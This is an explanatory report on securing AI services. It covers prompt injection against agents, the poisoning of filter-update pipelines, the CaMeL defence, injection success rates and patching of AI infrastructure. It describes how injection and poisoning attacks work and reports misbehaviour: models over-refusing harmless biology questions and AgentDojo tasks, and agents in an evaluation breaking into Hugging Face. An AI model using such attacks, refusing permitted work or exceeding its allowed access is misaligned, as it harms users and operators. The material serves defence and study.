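A filter can get worse at blocking older attacks when it is updated to block a new one. Testing every old case before release catches this, but small permitted losses can add up. SESG allows each update to score up to 5 points below the previous version, so five updates that each lose 4 points would all pass and leave the filter 20 points worse. This has not happened at Sangfor, where the score on classical Chinese was 96.7 after the first update and 96.2 after the sixth. An operator can prevent it by also comparing each new version with the best earlier score.

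Refusals of harmless requests can also increase, because staff hear about every attack that gets through but only about some of the innocent users who are turned away. Testing the filter on a fixed set of harmless requests catches some of these mistaken refusals before release, and the silent run catches more. After release, the operator can monitor complaints and the refusal rate for each subject.

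Developers sometimes accept this problem on purpose. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the correction on 7 August. Staff rewrote the constitution with advice from outside experts, generated new training data, retrained the filter and checked that it still blocked harmful content. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology questions passed to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

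A filter corrected in this way also needs to be tested against attacks, since the easiest way to reduce refusals is to make the filter less strict. Anthropic says the new filter still generally blocks harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how much it misses.

### Filters that are switched off by mistake

A filter can only block misuse in the traffic that passes through it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had access. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have revealed the problem.

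Anthropic later had a model search all the contractors' messages. It flagged 1,197 conversations, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and a sample of the others, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic now considers it more likely that there are similar faults it doesn't know about.

Two simple monitors would have helped, though better filter training would not. The first sends a harmless test message through every entry point each day. The filter must block this message, and the monitor raises an alarm if an answer comes back. The second counts refusals separately for each entry point. The contractors had about 400,000 exchanges a day, so at a refusal rate of 0.05% the filter should have stopped about 200 of them. A full day with no refusals would have clearly indicated a fault.

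Some exemptions are legitimate, since researchers may need answers that the filter blocks. Each exemption should have an owner and an end date, and exempt traffic should still go into the logs.

### Attackers who feed the update process

When a filter is trained on the attacks it receives, attackers can influence its training data. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a copy of Rapid Response, a published update method that Anthropic's safeguards also use. The method uses a model to turn each newly caught jailbreak into several training examples. The researchers planted prompt injections in some of the jailbreaks so that the model wrote misleading examples. They poisoned at most 1% of the training data.

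An attacker could make the filter block harmless requests or let harmful ones through. In one set of tests, it blocked up to 100% of harmless requests in a format the attacker had chosen. In others, it blocked 98% of questions about professional law, or 95% of questions that mentioned ChatGPT. An attacker could use this to make a service useless for one profession or to harm a competitor. The filter also let through up to 96% of harmful requests that contained a feature the attacker had chosen.

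Narrow attacks are the hardest to notice. If a poisoned filter blocks every exchange on a subject that accounts for 1,000 of the 10 million daily exchanges, the overall refusal rate rises only from 0.05% to 0.06%, which looks like ordinary variation. The refusal rate for that subject jumps to 100%, so an operator who tracks subjects separately would see the change on the first day of the silent run. A filter poisoned to allow harmful requests that contain a particular feature is worse, because no refusal rate reveals the problem until somebody sends a request with that feature.

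Ming and colleagues keep a person at the start of each SESG update, partly to make poisoning harder, but that may not be enough. The planted examples in Huang and colleagues' tests were working jailbreaks, so a reviewer who checked only whether the attack was real could have approved them. The damage appeared in the generated data. SESG also checks the labels in its generated data, which should remove many harmless texts marked as harmful, but Huang and colleagues did not test their attack against it. GuardrailAgent is exposed in a different way, because it collects jailbreaks and papers from the web, where anyone can publish, without human review.

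An operator can limit how many training examples come from any one account or source, and have people read a random sample of the generated data before training. If 1% of 4,000 examples are poisoned, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned example. Reading the sample at 20 seconds per example takes an hour and 40 minutes, which would nearly double the human work in an SESG update.

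## Protecting agents from instructions hidden in what they read

Misuse filters are designed to detect harmful requests from users. Prompt injection is harder to filter because the user's request is innocent and the planted instruction may look innocent too. For example, asking an assistant to forward a file is normal, and does harm only if the request comes from a stranger.

### From a planted sentence to a tool call

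An agent is a language model connected to tools, which are programs it can use to look things up or take actions. Suppose the retailer's customer-service agent can also post a free catalogue to any address. Someone writes to ask about a late parcel and adds a sentence, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to post a catalogue to a neighbour.

1. The retailer's program puts together the text for the model, which consists of the retailer's instructions, a description of each tool and the email, including the white sentence.
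2. The model reads all this as one sequence. Labels mark where the email begins and ends, but they are text as well, and the model has only learned from examples to treat what lies between them differently.
3. The model writes two tool calls, which are structured lines that name a tool and its inputs. One looks up the parcel and the other orders a catalogue.
4. The program carries out both. It can check that a call is correctly written, but not whose wish it expresses.
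5. The model writes a polite reply about the parcel, and nobody at the retailer notices the catalogue.

A chatbot without tools could at worst have given a strange answer, but an agent can do whatever its tools allow. The retailer can try to stop the second call at step 3, by using a model trained to ignore planted instructions, or at step 4, by having the program block it.

### Training on newly found attacks

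*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to resist such attacks. In the tests, each conversation contained an invented secret, such as a passport number, and the user asked for a summary of an email or calendar event that contained planted text. The attack succeeded if Gemini used a tool to send the secret to the attacker. The same planted text had to work in hundreds of conversations that the attacker had never seen.

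Three automated methods generated the planted texts. TAP has a language model propose variations and keeps those that bring Gemini closest to the tool call the attacker wants. In Actor-Critic, one model writes the text and another suggests improvements. Beam Search adds random fragments and keeps any that make the attack more likely to work. Producing a text that worked against the older Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10.

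The researchers then generated thousands of successful attacks and paired each with a response that did what the user had asked and ignored the hidden instructions. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these pairs. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool, so the calendar results show how well the training works for a tool it didn't cover.

| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
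|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate over the six combinations fell from 89% to 42%, but TAP still nearly always worked on the calendar. Shi and colleagues would have missed this if they had only replayed old attacks, because the success rate on 1,799 prompts with attacks written for Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18%.

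When the researchers added a second defence, a warning after the untrusted text telling the model not to reveal private information, TAP's success rate on the calendar fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. With the same warning, TAP's success rate against the untrained Gemini 2.0 was 10.8%, so most of the protection in this test came from the warning. The warning's drawback is that users sometimes want an agent to share private information, such as a passport number with an airline. These tests covered only the model, and the public versions of Gemini have further safeguards.

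OpenAI runs a similar cycle for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, which clicks and types on websites for its user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. The model can send a draft attack to a simulator, receive a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revise the draft before finalising it. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so its model has an advantage over outside attackers.

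The attacking model found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It published no success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

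Defences of this kind become less effective as attackers find new wordings. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a language model six rounds to improve each planted text, telling it only how often the text had worked. PIGuard, a filter built to detect injections, had stopped every attack in a standard fixed set, but the improved texts got past it 28% of the time on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. However, an operator can retrain a filter like this much faster than the agent's own model.

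The risk also depends on how specific the user's request is. Attacks against PIGuard succeeded 17% of the time when the user had spelled out the whole task, and 54% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document or web page said. In the second case, a planted instruction can look like part of the task. OpenAI advises users to give specific instructions and to keep the agent logged out of websites it doesn't need.

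### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, lets the program refuse the unwanted call even if planted text fools a model. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that runs a plan line by line. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the method. For the late parcel, a simplified plan might look like this:

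```
email  = read_email()
number = quarantined_model("Find the order number", email)
status = look_up_order(number)
send_reply(email.sender, status)
```

1. The planning model writes these lines before anything opens the email. It sees only the retailer's request, which is to tell this customer where the parcel is, and the descriptions of the tools.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and stores it under a name. The planning model never sees the contents.
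3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the order number. It has no tools of its own.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The order number carries a label showing that it came from an outsider's email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the retailer's rules and refuses the call if it breaks one.

The sentence in white text may fool the quarantined model, but the plan has no line that orders a catalogue, so none goes out. An attacker could still get the quarantined model to return another customer's order number. The rules in step 5 are meant to stop this, for example by letting the agent look up only the sender's own orders.

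CaMeL works outside the model, so a company that rents its model can use CaMeL without retraining anything. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares it with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on a computer or network. If the sandbox allows email, a planted instruction can still make the agent send out sensitive data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks where the contents of each message came from.

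### What CaMeL stops and which tasks it loses

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested the CaMeL defence on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, messaging and travel tasks with planted instructions. They divided the tools among several agents that give each other work, and ran 949 attacked tasks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 12.9% on average across the five models. With CaMeL on every agent, the average fell to 0.2%.

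All the remaining successful attacks happened when one agent handed work to another. The first agent copied text from a website into its instructions for the second, whose planning model treated the text as a trusted request. After Peters-Gill and colleagues made agents pass outside text separately from instructions, no attack succeeded on any model.

The result of zero in this test is more convincing than it would normally be with a fixed set of attacks, because CaMeL doesn't have to recognise an attack to stop it. Ma and colleagues, who used adaptive attacks, also found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall.

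CaMeL makes agents less useful, though. On a benchmark about industrial equipment, it lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures happened because CaMeL sets the plan in advance. If the parcel's status turns out to be "returned, address incomplete", an ordinary agent would go on to check the address, but CaMeL can do so only if the planning model has already written a branch for that case.

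Agents that work by looking at a screen are affected more, because so much can appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), plans needed about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. The paper's version of the defence kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. The paper also shows how an attacker can exploit the branches. For example, if the plan includes closing cookie notices, an advertisement that looks like one can get the agent to click on it and open the attacker's website.

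Attackers gain little against CaMeL by rewording their instructions, but changes to the surrounding system can weaken it. The retailer may add a tool without writing a rule for it, loosen an inconvenient rule, or connect a second agent. Keeping CaMeL current therefore mostly means reviewing permissions, whereas a trained defence needs regular training on new attacks.

### A simpler rule for permissions

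An operator that doesn't want to rebuild its agent can instead restrict which capabilities the agent combines. The leak that Shi and colleagues tested works only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. The simplest rule is that no agent may have all three capabilities unless a person approves each message before it goes out.

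The retailer's agent has all three because it reads strangers' emails, looks up customer records and writes replies. The retailer can limit the agent's access to the records of the customer it is answering, and send replies only to the address on that customer's account. The program should take the customer's identity from a login or a verified address, since anyone can type another person's name into an email. These limits avoid having staff approve every reply, which would defeat the agent's purpose.

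Ways for an agent to send out information are easy to overlook. In the calendar tests, the passport number leaked through a tool that edits the description of a shared event, which few people would think of as communication. Opening a web page can also leak data, because the address can contain the data.

The rule prevents leaks but not other kinds of damage. An agent without private data can still follow a stranger's instructions to delete files or spend money, so the tools for these actions need their own limits.

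### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each planted email independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once ($1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$). After 200 emails the chance is 87%. The attacker can also send one email to each of 10,000 companies with similar agents and expect about 100 successes.

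Repeated attacks are not independent in practice. VentureBeat reported in early 2026 that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, when it was operating a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts were independent, they would have reached that level after eight. Some tasks are evidently easy to attack while others resist many attempts, so applying the formula to the average success rate overstates the risk to the harder tasks. The formula can also understate the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure.

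Watching for failed attempts changes the arithmetic. Suppose the retailer notices one failed attempt in ten and then shuts the attacker out for good. At a success rate of 1%, even an attacker with unlimited patience succeeds with a probability of only

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.10} \approx 9\%.$$

This works only if the retailer can recognise the attacker again. Attackers can get new email addresses for free, so the retailer should block the content and pattern of the attack as well as the sender.

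### Injection rates measured in 2026

The security company Gray Swan ran a public contest with several AI laboratories and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

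Figures for newer models come mostly from system cards, in which developers report their own tests. Adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the Fable 5 card. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had few failures when attacks came directly through the chat, but more when they came through tools and outside content.

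| Model | What the test measured | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | All attempts by contestants | 0.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Attacks that had already beaten at least one model | 2.5% | Dziemian and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Work by screen, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
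| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Fable 5 | AgentDojo tasks divided among agents, fixed attacks | 1.5% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | The same | 0.0% | Peters-Gill and colleagues |

Opus 4.8 scored worse than Opus 4.6 on coding safety, but this may be because the attacks improved between the two tests. The same model can also get very different scores depending on whether it works with code or a screen, how many attempts each attacker has, and whether the extra safeguards are on.

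The definition of success differs too. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for a single exchange, because contestants could see the whole conversation and knew which tool call they needed. But in most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent's reply also hid what it had done. An attacker who doesn't mind discovery would count every harmful action, and the most robust models carried one out in 1% to 3% of attempts.

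A company choosing between models should therefore compare results from the same test, run in the same period. Outside testers make this easier. For example, Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Gray Swan's injection test among the pre-release checks on Beam. The company choosing a model should then test its own agent, because no published figure covers the particular tools its agent uses.

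### Which actions to restrict

The retailer can estimate, for each tool, what a single successful injection would cost. Suppose its agent receives 1,000 planted emails a year and 1% of them work. Ten unwanted catalogues at $3 each would cost $30, ten false refunds at $200 each would cost $2,000, and ten leaks of the customer database at $2 million each would cost $20 million. No realistic improvement in detection would reduce the cost of the leaks to an acceptable level.

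An action needs a restriction built into the system's design if a single successful attack would do serious harm that the retailer can't undo. Such actions include sending private data out, making large payments, deleting records, running code and changing anyone's permissions. Detecting attacks is enough where the harm is small, reversible and easy to notice.

| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Look up an order | By design: only orders belonging to the verified customer |
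| Reply to the customer | By design: only to the address on the account |
| Issue a refund | By design: only to the original payment card, with staff approval above $50 |
| Email any other address | By design: staff approve each message |
| Post a free catalogue | Detection: an alarm if the daily number is unusual |

The program around the model has to enforce these limits. If they appear only in the model's instructions, the model may follow a planted sentence instead.

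Adding a tool already calls for a short risk review. For injection, the retailer should check five things each time:

- whether outsiders can write any of the text that the tool brings in, including file names, reviews and calendar invitations;
- what private data the tool can reach;
- whether it can send anything out, even indirectly;
- whether it completes a dangerous combination with the tools the agent already has;
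- whether another agent stands behind it, and might take text from an email as an instruction.

The fourth check is the easiest to miss because the new tool may be harmless on its own. A tool that reads web pages adds little risk to an agent that can only write notes. But if the agent handles contracts and can send email, anyone with a website could use a page to ask it to email them the contracts.

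### Objections about cost and usefulness

One objection to CaMeL is that it does worst on tasks people can't specify in advance, which are the tasks they want agents for. This is a real drawback, but it mostly affects tasks where outside text decides what the agent does next, and those are also the easiest for attackers to exploit. An operator can use a fixed plan for tasks involving payments and private records, and use an ordinary agent with no access to either for open-ended research.

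Less strict designs interfere less with an agent's tasks. Two that Ma and colleagues tested, Progent and ROPE, limit which tools an agent may use or where sensitive inputs may come from. Both reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points, but Progent still let through 7.7% of adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini.

Detection makes agents less useful too. In the same tests, the filters PIGuard and ProtectAI cut task completion by a quarter to a half, because they removed harmless text that the agent needed. Training may have a similar effect. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless AgentDojo tasks, possibly because it had learned to associate the benchmark with attacks.

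If an agent asks for approval 500 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to read, staff will spend nearly an hour and a half a day reading requests, and they will soon approve them without reading. The remedy is to ask rarely. For example, if the program itself limits refunds to the original card, staff need to review only the few large ones.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in one test without CaMeL, so the strongest models probably don't need such restrictions for a tool that posts catalogues. But that test used a fixed set of attacks, which is too weak to rely on for a tool that can send out a customer database. Attackers had beaten Opus 4.6 in more than half of the screen-based cases by the 200th attempt, even with its safeguards on.

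## Patching the software around the model

The program around an agent enforces the limits on its tools. A flaw in that program may let an intruder take over the machine it runs on and ignore those limits. Operators therefore have to keep patching ordinary software, however good their filters and permission rules are.

### What an AI service runs on

Suppose a customer of the company with two data centres uploads a spreadsheet and asks the chatbot about it. A web server receives the question and passes it to a gateway, which checks the customer's account and chooses a model. A serving program loads the model's weights and runs them on the accelerators through drivers, the software that lets an operating system use hardware. A data tool reads the spreadsheet. If the answer also depends on the customer's calendar, a connector logs in and fetches the calendar.

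Each of these programs uses outside packages, which use further packages, so the company runs far more code than its staff wrote. The dependency scan for the cryptographic inventory already lists much of that code.

Some model files can also run code. Pickle, an older Python format, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and a program follows them when it loads the file. An attacker can therefore use a pickle file to take over the server that loads it. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and a description of their layout, so the company should accept only such formats from outside. A pickle file with a valid signature can still be harmful, because the signature only shows who issued it.

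### Recent flaws and poisoned packages

LiteLLM is a gateway to models from many suppliers, and it often holds the access keys for all of them. In March 2026, attackers published two versions containing malware on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), they used a publishing token exposed through a compromise of Trivy, a security tool. The malware ran on installation and sent the machine's credentials to the attackers.

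The first user reported the malware after 79 minutes, and PyPI blocked the poisoned versions 2 hours and 32 minutes after their upload. By then people and automated systems had downloaded them more than 119,000 times. A similar attack on telnyx, another Python package, lasted 3 hours and 42 minutes.

A bug in the attackers' malware helped expose the LiteLLM attack. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* explains that the bug started endless copies of a process and crashed the machine. Better-written malware might have gone unnoticed for longer. Trend Micro told anyone who had updated to assume that their keys were stolen and replace them, because a stolen key still works after the package is deleted.

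Attackers also exploit accidental flaws in AI software. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) describes attacks on Langflow, a tool for building AI workflows. The security company VulnCheck, where Garrity works, runs vulnerable machines on the internet to see who attacks them. Intruders used two Langflow flaws to enter these machines, steal credentials, mine cryptocurrency and try to reach other computers.

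Software that supports the hardware can be just as dangerous. In May 2025 researchers from the security company Wiz demonstrated a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which gives isolated programs access to GPUs. A malicious program could use the flaw to escape its isolation and take control of the whole machine, including other customers' data on a shared server. Nvidia released a fix about two months later.

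### How many flaws AI systems find

In April 2026, Anthropic began giving selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to search their own software for flaws. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before.

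Other AI systems find serious flaws too. Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve* reports that the company AISLE found all 12 flaws that OpenSSL fixed in a coordinated release in January 2026.

Anthropic also uses its models to scan open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Openwall (2026), which hosts a security mailing list, recorded the early totals for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the later ones:

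| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about 3. At that pace, the maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even without new reports. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches and sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check. Some reports are also too recent for anyone to expect a patch.

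Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include flaws that maintainers had already patched, which were 75 of the 530 serious ones reported at the time. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Garrity is more sceptical in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that over 90% of the flaws it checks are real, because its public record then listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Anthropic's figure includes real bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. The total therefore overstates the urgent work, but maintainers still have to read each report to learn which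 flaws matter.

Companies that fix their own code are coping better than volunteer maintainers. Anthropic's customers used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Volunteers are falling behind, so the company with two data centres should remove packages it doesn't need and offer engineers' time to the small projects it can't do without.

The published flaws include several in software that an AI service may use, such as the web server nginx, the Linux kernel, and runc and Firecracker, two programs that isolate workloads. Another is a memory error in the cryptographic library libgcrypt, in its code for the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA, so a company that moves to post-quantum algorithms has new code to patch.

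### How soon attackers exploit flaws

Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time between a patch and the first attack, as measured by Google's security researchers, fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that attacks began before the patch came out, which Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) says now happens routinely. However, the average can be negative even if most attacks come after the patch, because a few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can pull it down.

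Garrity instead used a median, which is less sensitive to such cases. Among flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, the median time from publication to the first evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Attackers exploited about 23% of these flaws on or before the day of publication, down from 29%. Patching quickly could still have prevented many attacks on the other 77%.

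Newly published flaws rose by 45% from the previous half-year, but newly exploited ones rose by only 10%. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, about the same share as for all flaws. Garrity concludes that the danger from AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped relative to the evidence.

That is a fair reading of early 2026 but a weak basis for predicting 2027. In late May, Anthropic had not yet released a model like Mythos Preview to the public, and evidence of an attack often appears long after the flaw is published. So far, AI has clearly given defenders more to patch, but whether it has changed the number of attacks is much less certain.

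The models' attacking skills are improving quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures how long the security tasks that a model completes 80% of the time would take a human. In February 2026 AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or nearly sixfold growth per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

A later version of Mythos Preview also completed both of AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. These networks had no active defences and the model started with a foothold inside, so the results don't show how often it would succeed against a well-defended company.

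AISI found that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, was four to seven months behind the best closed models on security tasks. Anyone can download such a model and run it without the developer's filters or account bans. A company planning next year's patching should assume that ordinary criminals will have the abilities of today's best models.

### Which patch comes first

Most organisations start with a flaw's severity score, which runs from 0 to 10. The score describes how much harm the flaw could do in general, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or what a particular machine contains. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered US federal agencies to set patching deadlines by four questions instead:

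- Can outsiders reach the machine from the internet?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does the attacker gain total or only partial control of the machine?

The deadlines range from three days to the machine's next major upgrade. At one large agency, about 1% of flaws had to be fixed within three days and 60% could wait for an upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If the company with two data centres had 2,000 unpatched flaws in the same proportions, about 20 would need fixing within three days and 1,200 could wait for an upgrade.

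The likelihood of exploitation and what the vulnerable machine can reach also help to rank the remaining flaws. EPSS, a free score that the incident-response association FIRST updates daily, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. CISA's questions cover control of the vulnerable machine, but an intruder may care more about the keys stored on it.

Suppose the company learns of three flaws on the same morning. The deadlines follow the description of CISA's rules in Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026):

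| | Search database | Gateway | Training dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity score | 9.1 | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| Known exploitation | No, with a 1% chance in the next 30 days | Yes | Yes |
| Reachable from the internet | No | Yes | No |
| Attack can be automated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Control gained | Partial | Total | Partial |
| What the machine can reach | Public web pages collected for training | Keys for every model supplier | A login for the storage that holds the weights |
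| CISA's deadline | 60 days | 3 days, with a check for intruders | 14 days |

The company should fix the gateway first and then the dashboard, both within three days. The dashboard is urgent because an intruder there might get to the model weights. The database has the highest score but can wait. If its EPSS score jumps, for instance after someone publishes an attack tool, the company should move it up.

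Patching the gateway doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. The company should therefore save the contents of the machine's memory before patching, since a restart would erase them. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's recommended timetable, in which staff collect evidence and patch within 24 hours, look for signs of an intruder on the second day and finish a report by the end of the third.

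CISA's catalogue is incomplete. VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited flaws against its own machines in the first half of 2026, and CISA had listed only 12 of them. Both Langflow flaws were missing. The company should check more than one list. It should also assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't, as does FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use.

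The three-day deadline may also be too ambitious. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median fix took 43 days. CyberScoop quotes Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, as doubting that more than a hundred agencies can meet it. Postponing the 60% that can wait should free some staff time, but it won't help an agency that doesn't know which of its machines are on the internet. CISA's timetable applies to agencies from 7 December 2026.

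### When to wait before updating

A company that installs every new version as soon as it is released fixes known flaws quickly but risks installing malware. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any version released less than, say, three days ago. A three-day cooldown would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and telnyx, but it would delay the fix for the gateway until CISA's deadline.

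Let $e$ be the chance per day that someone exploits the flaw, $d$ the number of days the company waits, and $p$ the chance that the new version is poisoned. If both kinds of attack would do equal harm, and waiting would avoid every poisoned version, the company should install the fix immediately when

$$1 - (1-e)^d > p.$$

If the gateway faces a 5% chance of attack each day, waiting three days carries about a 14% risk of attack. Waiting would make sense only if more than one in seven new versions were poisoned, and the rate for any established package is far lower. If an update only adds features, $e$ is zero and waiting is safer.

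A workable rule is to skip the cooldown only if a published advisory lists the installed version as vulnerable and the flaw's deadline is 14 days or less. Every other update waits three days. The database fix can wait that long because the company has 60 days to install it. Dependabot and Renovate, two common update tools, skip the cooldown for security updates by default.

Attackers could exploit this rule by describing a poisoned version as an urgent fix. The company should confirm the advisory with a source other than the package's own page and choose the fixed version with the fewest other changes. It can then run that version for four hours on a test machine that holds no real credentials, since PyPI blocked both poisoned packages within that time.

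A cooldown works only if somebody examines new versions while everyone else waits. Security researchers scan PyPI for malware, and reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic block on the telnyx package. But people discovered the LiteLLM attack because machines crashed, and malware that caused no visible problems for a week would get past a three-day cooldown.

The company should also use lock files, which record the exact version and a hash of every package. Without a lock file, a server may fetch new code each time somebody reinstalls a program. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations took the latest version. A lock file also keeps old flaws in place, so the company needs a scanner that compares the file with new security advisories every day.

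### Limiting the damage before a patch exists

Sometimes a flaw has no patch. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, points out that CISA's guidance doesn't address this case. Until a patch is available, the company has to limit what an intruder can do.

The company can begin by isolating the vulnerable program. If customers don't need the affected feature, the company can switch it off or take the machine off the internet. It should also restrict outgoing connections. The gateway needs to contact only a few model suppliers, and a machine that builds software needs little more than the package repository. If the company allows connections only to a list of permitted addresses, malware like that in LiteLLM could still read the machine's keys but would have trouble sending them out.

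Isolation software can have flaws too, as the Nvidia case showed, so the company shouldn't run a stranger's code on the same machine as its model weights. Test environments need the same care. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Short-lived credentials limit how long an intruder can use a stolen key. A thief who takes a key at a random moment can use it for six months on average if it is valid for a year, but for only 30 minutes if it is valid for an hour. PyPI recommends that package developers replace permanent publishing tokens with short-lived ones, because attackers use stolen tokens to poison the next package. Short-lived credentials don't stop an intruder who stays on the machine and can collect each new key as it arrives.

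The company should be able to replace every key quickly, and should rehearse doing so. After a theft, staff should first disconnect the infected machine and then issue new keys from a clean one. Otherwise the malware may steal the replacements. They should also cancel the old keys, since issuing a new key doesn't always disable the one it replaces.

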